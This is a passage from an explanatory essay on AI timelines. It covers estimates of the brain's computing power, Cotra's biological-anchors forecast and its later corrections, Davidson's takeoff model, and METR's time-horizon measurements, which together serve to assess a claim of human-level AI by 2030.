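The low and high columns are Carlsmith's, and the middle column is the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale. One FLOP per spike is enough if only the spike's effect on the receiving neuron's voltage matters, because a computer can represent that effect with a single addition. A hundred FLOPs is enough to also represent how the effect rises and fades over time, and the changes in synapses that make up learning.

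Modeling the brain also requires computing when each neuron fires. A simple model of a neuron needs about 13,000 FLOP/s, so 100 billion neurons need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A much more detailed model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane, brings the total to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Both totals are within the range in the table.

The total could still be far too low. Some researchers trained an artificial neural network to predict the behaviour of one detailed simulated neuron, and the network needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate per neuron, the whole brain would need 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this result little weight, because the researchers were trying to predict every spike very precisely, and a smaller network might have been enough.

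It could also be far too high. The same method, applied to a computer chip, would count one FLOP for every transistor at every tick of the clock. For Nvidia's V100, the $10,000 chip of 2020, that gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the chip actually does. The estimate for the brain may be too high for a similar reason if the brain uses large groups of unreliable neurons to do what one reliable component could do.

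### Other ways to get a number

Carlsmith also updates Moravec's approach of scaling up from a part whose function is known. Neural networks that predict the retina's output, spike by spike, imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But nobody knows whether the networks are that big because the retina's task requires it or because their designers had no reason to make them smaller.

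Estimates based on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, are lower. A program that labels photographs about as well as people do needs roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten images a second. To scale this up, Carlsmith has to guess how much of the visual cortex does the same job, and how much bigger the program would have to be to handle unusual images as well as people do. His guesses lead to estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and admits that one of his guesses is arbitrary.

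Physics might set an upper limit on how much computing the brain does. By Landauer's principle, erasing one binary digit (bit) of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary operation on two 8-bit numbers leaves one 8-bit result and so erases at least eight bits, which limits a computer with the brain's energy supply to about 10²¹ such operations per second. But the brain doesn't have to work by ordinary arithmetic, and in theory a machine can compute while erasing almost nothing. Carlsmith is more persuaded by the fact that a single spike releases billions of times the minimum heat, so the brain is evidently far from the physical limit.

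The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. On one rough estimate, the V100 chip moves data ten times as fast as the brain over short distances and 300 times as fast over long distances. If the ratio of communication to processing is similar in brains and chips, the brain does no more than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Another estimate, which uses a different measure of communication and compares the brain with supercomputers, gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate and gave them little weight.

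He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. The central figure depends almost entirely on the synapse count. The other three methods are mostly just consistent with it, which is weaker support than if all four had produced the same figure.

Later research hasn't narrowed the range much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated that human behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, conveys only about ten binary digits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. The low output rate doesn't show that the brain computes little, because a small output can take a huge amount of computing. Carlsmith's example is a number of about 800 binary digits, which took 900 years of processor time to split into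 its two prime factors.

### The brain against a current chip

Nvidia rates its B200, a chip that data centres have been installing since 2025, at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit precision would be adequate for modelling synapses, so comparing this rate with estimates for the brain is reasonable.

| Estimate for the brain | FLOP/s | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
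| Moravec, retina scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | 0.02 |
| Kurzweil, connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 4 |
| Carlsmith, synapse count | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 0.002–22 |
| Carlsmith, central value | 10¹⁵ | 0.2 |
| Carlsmith, networks that predict the retina | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ | 2–22,000 |
| Carlsmith, energy limit for 8-bit operations | 10²¹ | 220,000 |

By the central estimate, one chip could do the computing of four or five brains, but it doesn't have enough memory to store one. If each synapse holds about a byte, the brain's memory is 100 to 1,000 terabytes, and holding it would take roughly 500 to 5,000 of these chips. Carlsmith's figures all assume that the computer has enough memory and can access it fast enough, and in practice those requirements are often harder to meet than processing speed.

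### Why the hardware was not enough

Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. That is more than Moravec, Kurzweil or Bostrom estimated for the brain, and above the top of Carlsmith's synapse-based range. If human-level AI needed only powerful enough hardware, Fugaku could have run it that year.

Moravec could reply that he never expected anyone to use such an expensive machine for the purpose. The economist Robin Hanson pressed him on this, arguing that if the power of the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest (Hanson and Moravec 1998). Moravec still held that, as things stood, computing power was what limited AI. He had some evidence for this. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers mostly worked on machines of about 1 MIPS, because as computers got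 cheaper, more people got them instead of each person getting a more powerful one. When researchers' machines did get faster in the 1990s, programs for reading text and recognising speech improved quickly.

The history of AI since then fits Moravec's view better than McCarthy's. Neural networks were an old idea that worked far better once researchers had the computing to train big ones. This shows that a shortage of computing can hold AI back, but not that human-level AI appears when the shortage ends.

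Researchers can have more than enough computing power to simulate a nervous system without knowing what to compute, as the tiny worm *C. elegans* shows. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, the figure behind the very high estimate of 10²¹ for people, its nervous system would need only 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a small fraction of what one V100 can do. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

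Developers now get around this ignorance by training a system instead of designing its behaviour by hand, but training takes far more computing than running the result. An image-labelling network that Carlsmith cites took about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The gap is wider for language models. Running the largest Llama 3.1 model at 50 tokens per second takes about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, enough to run the model at that speed for 30,000 years.

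Moravec distinguished training from use. He imagined factory computers, a thousand times as powerful as a robot's, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot. But he forecast when the robot's computer would arrive, not when somebody would be able to afford the factory's and know how to use it, which was the date that mattered. Estimating that date from the brain's FLOP/s requires further assumptions about how much training a mind needs, which later forecasters also tried to take from biology.

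For the claim about 2030, the brain's FLOP/s are more useful as a check on running costs. If a B200 rents for $5 an hour, the limit of $250 an hour for an accountant's work pays for 50 chips. Even at less than half their rated speed, they would do about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, enough for any estimate in Carlsmith's synapse range. Price alone would make the claim false only if the work needed something like 10²¹ FLOP/s, because renting 220,000 chips would cost more than a million dollars an hour. The Llama figures suggest that useful models need far less, so if the claim fails, it will probably be because nobody has trained the right system by the end of 2029.

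## From a computing requirement to a date

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could pay for it. A transformative model is a single model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. Moravec's forecast had not estimated when somebody could afford the training.

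Cotra's central date was about 2050, which now looks much too late. The calculation is simple enough that we can find where the error came from and how much of the date depended on the brain.

### Six estimates of the cost of training

Cotra didn't know which biological quantity was the right guide, so she used six and gave each a weight. Three start from the size of the brain. She took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central figure, and multiplied it by ten in case engineers' designs are less efficient than evolution's. If it resembled the networks of 2020, a neural network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is close to the number of synapses in a brain.

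Bigger networks need more training examples. Each example also costs more if the model has to work for a long time before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra calls this stretch of work the effective horizon length. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while a model that runs a company might have to wait a year. The cost is then

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples,

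where a "second" is however long the model takes to process what a person would process in one second. With a horizon of about nine hours (3 × 10⁴ seconds), Cotra's median implies roughly 10¹⁴ examples, so the total is 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customers' phone calls might learn most of what it needs from predicting the next word, because most of the difficulty is in producing sensible English. Learning how to pick up a new profession might require feedback over years. Real training would probably mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from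 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing speed and assumes long horizons, but it sets the number of parameters at 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched through compact recipes for growing brains rather than all possible brains, and perhaps engineers could do the same. A mouse's genome is about as long as ours, so on this view researchers in 2020 could have spent about $2 million to train a mouse-sized model that learned unfamiliar video games quickly. Various attempts to build models like that had failed, which was one reason Cotra was sceptical of the anchor.

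The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, because AI models need far more experience than people do and because human products tend to cost much more to make than their natural counterparts. She then ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and gave less weight to everything up to 10²⁷. If so little computing were enough, some company would probably have done it already and made a fortune. These adjustments raised the median to 10²⁸.

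The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with about the 10⁴ FLOP/s of a nematode worm, over a period of 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
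| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, about half a minute per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with one parameter per byte of the genome, years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network, about nine hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network, about a year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
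| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The largest anchor requires ten trillion times as much computing as the smallest, and even that may be too little. Cotra counted the computing on a planet where evolution did produce people, so the selection effect that weakens the evolutionary argument applies here too. If evolution succeeds on only one suitable planet in a million, a search as blind as evolution's would need about a million times as much computing on average. The last row of the table partly allows for this possibility.

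### When a developer can afford it

Cotra then projected how much computing a developer could buy. *Grokking bioanchors*, by the research group Epoch AI, summarises Cotra's trends but gives slightly different weights for some anchors. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly to about $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computing requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

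Cotra accounted for better algorithms by lowering the computing requirement. Later forecasters usually keep the requirement fixed and count each FLOP for more, which is equivalent. They use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If the algorithms of 2024 need a tenth as much computing as those of 2022 for the same result, then 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 counts as 10²⁶ FLOP in 2022 terms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some of the gain comes from better data, so "algorithmic progress" is not quite the right name for it.

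Under Cotra's trends, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year from 2025 on. The probability for each year is the share of her distribution of requirements that lies below that year's effective compute. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, gives the resulting probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Epoch AI puts the probability by 2030, the deadline in the claim, at about 8%.

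These are probabilities that somebody could afford the computing, not that the AI would exist. Cotra thought the model probably gave too high a chance in the near future, when regulation or some other obstacle might get in the way, and too low a chance in the distant future, when researchers might have found a cheaper method. Her limits on spending and progress also strongly affect the later dates. According to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, the evolution anchor reaches a 50% chance only around 2090 and then stays there, because by then only economic growth is still increasing the amount of computing somebody could afford.

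### A worked example

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose that a transformative model needs 10³⁵ FLOP, a little more than the median for the medium horizon. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that training of this kind would cost about a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than all the wealth in the world. The wait is

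years = log₁₀(required ÷ present) ÷ log₁₀(growth per year).

The requirement is 10¹² times the starting point. The wait in years is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, which is 12, divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the wait is 12/0.556, or about 22 years, until 2042. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, the wait is 12/1.029, or about 12 years, until 2032.

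Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) compares the growth rate that Cotra's approach predicted, 3.6, with the actual rate of 10.7. The 3.6 is probably too high, because her trends from 2025 imply about 2.5. At 2.5, the wait is 30 years, which happens to end in 2050, her central date.

| Requirement in FLOP | Years from 2020 at 3.6 times a year | Years from 2020 at 10.7 times a year |
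|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (lifetime) | 9 | 5 |
| 10³¹ (short horizon) | 14 | 8 |
| 3 × 10³³ (genome) | 19 | 10 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (medium horizon) | 21 | 11 |
| 10³⁸ (long horizon) | 27 | 15 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 32 | 17 |

A requirement a hundred times higher delays the date by 3.6 years at the slower growth rate and 1.9 years at the faster one, so it matters less which anchor is right when effective compute grows faster. Raising the growth rate from a factor of 3.6 a year to 10.7 brings the date forward by ten years. Cotra would have had to cut the requirement by a factor of about 300,000 to get the same effect.

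### Whether the brain's computing can inform a date at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in the 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be informative. He thought the same was true of computing. Even if Moravec was right about the biology, he couldn't get a date from it, because he didn't know what people would be able to do with that much computing. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had the same problem, although she had added the computing needed for training. He expected the first AGI to use a method that her quantities didn't describe.

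Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the report, but in a reply to sceptics, Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that it was still useful for setting a rough latest date for AI. The anchors describe a very wasteful way to build AI, and by the time somebody can afford it, somebody will probably have built AI that way or more cheaply. Yudkowsky objected that the anchors give a latest date only if the wasteful method would work at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain, and trained as models were at the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

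The evidence so far has favoured Karnofsky in that disagreement. As Astral Codex Ten notes, the regular relationship between training compute and performance has mostly held, and no new paradigm has replaced the one Cotra assumed. But his defence also concedes a lot. A latest date of about 2050 is a good reply to someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 2029 and 2045, which they must do to judge the claim about 2030.

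Yudkowsky also suspected that Cotra's model had so many adjustable inputs that users could get whatever date they found reasonable. Kokotajlo, the forecaster who compared brains with birds, has since recalled changing the inputs he disagreed with in the spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method can yield 2030 or 2050 equally well, people don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both men could be right, since people can learn from a model what their opinions imply, even if the model isn't evidence for those opinions.

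Other critics accepted the framework but questioned its inputs. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the complicated model rested mostly on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford even something as absurd as re-running evolution. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* similarly argues that Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on the trends that turn it into a date.

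Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident. Cotra gave the requirement a very wide range but used single values for important trends, such as how fast computing would get cheaper. In the worked example, someone who thought growth factors of 3.6 and 10.7 equally likely would have given a 50% chance of reaching 10³⁵ FLOP by 2032, while someone who used only 3.6 would not have expected to reach it before 2042.

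### How the forecast turned out

In 2022, Cotra lowered her central date to 2040. By early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

Cotra predicted spending well. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares some of her inputs with forecasts that superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament. Their median estimate for the most expensive training run up to 2024 was $35 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Cotra's figure was two or three times that amount, and the superforecasters' median was less than a tenth of it.

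The main error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra started from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who took image-recognition programs released between 2012 and 2019 and retrained each until it was as accurate as AlexNet, the best program of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a model nobody has trained. She acknowledged doing very little research on this input.

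Progress turned out to be faster than in the study. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts it at about 200% a year, while Cotra had expected about 30%. Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies effective compute by 14, and growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 59,000. Alexander argues that researchers had already found most of the possible savings on AlexNet's task because it was easy, while there was still plenty of room for improvement at the frontier.

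In the worked example, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress shortens the wait for 10³⁵ FLOP from 22 years to 13. Correcting only the growth in physical computing shortens it to 18. Cotra's limits on algorithmic gains were also too low. For the short-horizon anchor, she allowed a hundredfold gain by 2100, which developers would reach in a little over four years at 200% a year.

### How well anyone can measure algorithmic progress

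The corrected rate is itself uncertain. Several estimates have algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading, because some of the estimates concern training a model and another concerns running it. The rate also depends on the size of the models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes an estimate in which efficiency doubles every 13 months, instead of every eight, in small training runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of that gain comes from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

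Other estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability has fallen about 60-fold a year. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a better one. If algorithms at the frontier had improved 60-fold a year since 2020, effective compute would have passed 10³⁵ FLOP in 2025. Either catch-up progress is the wrong rate for this calculation or a transformative model needs much more than 10³⁵ FLOP.

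### Davidson's model and the date of 2030

In Cotra's model, transformative AI arrives all at once. Tom Davidson, also then at Open Philanthropy, replaced this with gradual automation in the 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. As AI takes over more tasks, it attracts more investment and helps with AI research, so effective compute grows faster. The model depends heavily on the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of the world's tasks than to do a certain share of them. Davidson's central estimate is that going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes 100 times more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another 10,000 times more. He expected AI to go from 20% to 100% in about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. Adding the feedback from gradual automation moved the central date from 2053 to 2043.

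In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data. Astral Codex Ten reports that with the corrected numbers the model predicts AGI in 2030, and concludes that Cotra's approach was sound apart from one or two inputs.

The details of the revision make this less clear. *Takeoff speeds update*, apparently the same work with slightly different figures, raises the model's growth of effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12. On its own, this moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. It also lowers the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000, which on its own moves the date to 2032. Together, the two changes move it to late 2028 in the central scenario, and the average over a range of scenarios is 2030.

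The lower requirement has little to do with the human brain. It starts from a guess that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then uses the effective FLOP gap to estimate how much more compute it would take to do them all. *Takeoff speeds update* acknowledges that the guess is hard to check. The estimate of the gap still draws partly on biology, because one of the seven considerations Davidson used was how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

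### How much of the corrected date comes from the brain

Events have supported Cotra's view that computing would drive progress and that forecasters could measure its growth, but they have not shown that a brain-sized network, or any other biological quantity, gives the right requirement. The 2030 date depends on a much lower requirement, taken from existing AI systems. Forecasters can also estimate the requirement without using the brain at all. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates it from scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's errors to its training compute, and then calculates a date in much the same way.

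Alexander defends the anchors by pointing out that the high and low ones roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium horizon barely changes the forecast. That is true, but at the growth rate that occurred, any requirement between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP gives a date between 2028 and 2035. Since an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten million and still be only a few years out, landing near the right date is weak evidence that the estimate was good.

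Evidence about the individual anchors is thin. Growing 10.7 times a year, effective compute passed 10²⁸ FLOP around the start of 2025, and no transformative model appeared, which counts against the lifetime anchor. Astral Codex Ten also rules out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and has not transformed the world. That argument confuses METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks a model can complete, with Cotra's horizon, which describes the examples it trains on. Today's models get much of their ability from predicting the next word, and some can complete software tasks that take people many hours. If anything, this suggests short-horizon training can achieve more than Cotra expected. Effective compute is also still about a year from the short-horizon anchor's median of 10³¹ FLOP.

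Even the arrival of a transformative model wouldn't settle which anchor was right. Its developers would know how many FLOP they had used, but they would have to convert the total into 2020 terms, and nobody agrees on the rate. Over ten years, tripling every year gives a gain about a hundred times as large as doubling every 13 months, a difference large enough that people could mistake the genome anchor for the medium-horizon one.

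The computing requirement still matters for the claim about 2030 because the deadline falls in the middle of the plausible range. Ten years of growth at 10.7 times a year would bring effective compute to about 2 × 10³³ FLOP by the end of 2029. That is above the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which have a combined weight of 25%, and just below the genome anchor's median. A forecaster who kept Cotra's weights would therefore give a transformative model about a one-in-four chance of arriving by the deadline, roughly three times the chance Cotra gave it in 2020. If the calculation instead starts from current systems, growth of 12 times a year would take them from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³² FLOP in just under five years, by late 2029. That puts the chance nearer to even, and that calculation is for full automation of the economy, which is harder than the ordinary desk work in the claim.

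Both calculations assume that growth continues at its recent pace. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expects the growth of training compute to slow by around 2029. One reason, according to *Takeoff speeds update*, is that soon after 2030 the next generation of data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. Total computing capacity also grew by a factor of only 2.6 in the latest year measured by Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The largest training runs can therefore grow faster than that only by running for longer or using a bigger share of the chips.

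If growth in effective compute slowed from 10.7 times a year to 2.5 times a year at the start of 2030, developers would reach the medium-horizon requirement in about 2033 and the long-horizon one in about 2042. Without the slowdown, they would reach them in 2031 and 2035. A system that narrowly missed the claim's deadline might therefore arrive several years late rather than several months.

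## Measuring machines against people

The revised date of 2030 for AGI depends partly on a guess that the best systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Replacing that guess with a measurement requires a unit, and most researchers base theirs on human performance. They measure a machine by how long people need for the tasks it can do, how many people could do those tasks, or where its scores would fall in a representative group of people. Each method depends on testing people properly, which is slower and more expensive than testing machines.

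### Timing skilled people

METR's time horizon is the best-known of these measures. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed it as a way to describe AI's abilities in human terms. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works like this:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can.
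2. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).
3. An AI agent gets the same instructions and tries each task six times, and a program marks the results.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the agent's time horizon.

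The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging it gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, which METR (2026) writes as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

If *h* is 27 hours and β is 1, the agent completes half of 27-hour tasks and a third of 54-hour tasks. Its horizon is then 6 hours 45 minutes at 80% success and only 16 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

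An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 always gets right could rely on it for those, even though a 50% success rate sounds useless for most jobs.

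The steps of a long task must also depend on one another. METR has in mind something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

### From a day's work to a month's

The familiar doubling time of about seven months comes from METR's first data, which ran from 2019 to early 2025. By November 2026, when the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A working month is about 167 hours, so getting there from 27 hours takes

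log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings.

That is about 9.5 months at the recent rate, ending in September 2027, or about 18 months at the older rate, ending around June 2028. Both dates are well before the deadline in the claim about 2030.

Short projections of this kind have a fairly good record. When the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours, and Cotra soon concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

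Changing the tasks can change the trend. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As older models moved down and newer ones moved up, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty and that the new collection was better overall.

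The choice of starting year matters even more. On the new tasks, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019 (with the old estimates for the earliest models), 131 days if it starts in 2023, and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Forecasters who think progress has permanently sped up will use a recent figure, while those who think the last two years were a spurt will use the long-run figure, and the horizons alone aren't enough to tell who is right.

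### The missing human times

Human completion times are least well measured for the longest tasks, which matter most for a projection to tasks that take a working month. The January 2026 collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. The older collection had only 14 tasks that long, but METR had timed people on 6 of them.

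Measuring human performance on long tasks is expensive and slow. Suppose METR pays four people $100 an hour to attempt a 167-hour task. That task costs $66,800, and fifty like it cost $3.3 million, even if nobody gives up halfway. Each person also needs a month to do the task. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models will improve noticeably during that month.

The results were correspondingly imprecise. METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added harder tasks, which METR estimates would take people far longer.

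Two reanalyses examine how much errors in human completion times affect METR's results. One, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), notes that METR treats each human time as exactly known, ignores people who failed, and uses an estimate for tasks nobody completed. Allowing for these uncertainties changed the doubling time by no more than 10%, but changed the horizons much more. If METR's human times are all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, because the times of people who succeed understate the difficulty of tasks that many others fail.

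These results are reassuring for forecasters because a mistake that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the whole trend up or down without changing the doubling time. But ErnestScribbler could not test for a mistake that grows with the length of the task. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

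The other reanalysis tests whether human time is a good measure of a task's difficulty for a machine. In fitting its curve, METR assumed that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises about as METR assumed outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

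GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes was in the flat stretch, where difficulty rises little with task length, so some of the progress in the years after its release looks more dramatic on METR's chart than it was. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But their data include few tasks longer than a day, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way up to a month. A 167-hour horizon would come sooner if there is another flat stretch, and later if there is a steep one.

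### Tasks that need judgement

Companies can train models on problems like METR's original ones by rewarding the models whenever a grading program accepts their answer. The measure therefore covers the type of work AI should be best at.

The November update included some tasks without clear answers. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models are improving, though. METR rates test designs from models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas designs from a year earlier were clearly below it.

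Those ratings don't include how long the work takes a person, so nobody can convert "borderline above the bar" into hours or calculate a doubling time from it. Yet many desk jobs consist largely of this kind of work, such as deciding which complaint is serious or what a client really wants.

Marking standards can also hide weaknesses in the software being tested. METR found that agents do much worse when a person judges whether their work is usable than when a program checks whether it passes certain tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that none of the models in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are long out of date, but messy tasks are probably still harder for models than tidy ones.

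METR's tasks also differ from a job in that the people METR times have never seen the project before. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who knows the project might need half as long. In that case a 167-hour horizon would match only two weeks of an established employee's work, and the horizon would have to double again to match a month. This matters for the claim about 2030 because it compares the system with graduates who have had a year in the job.

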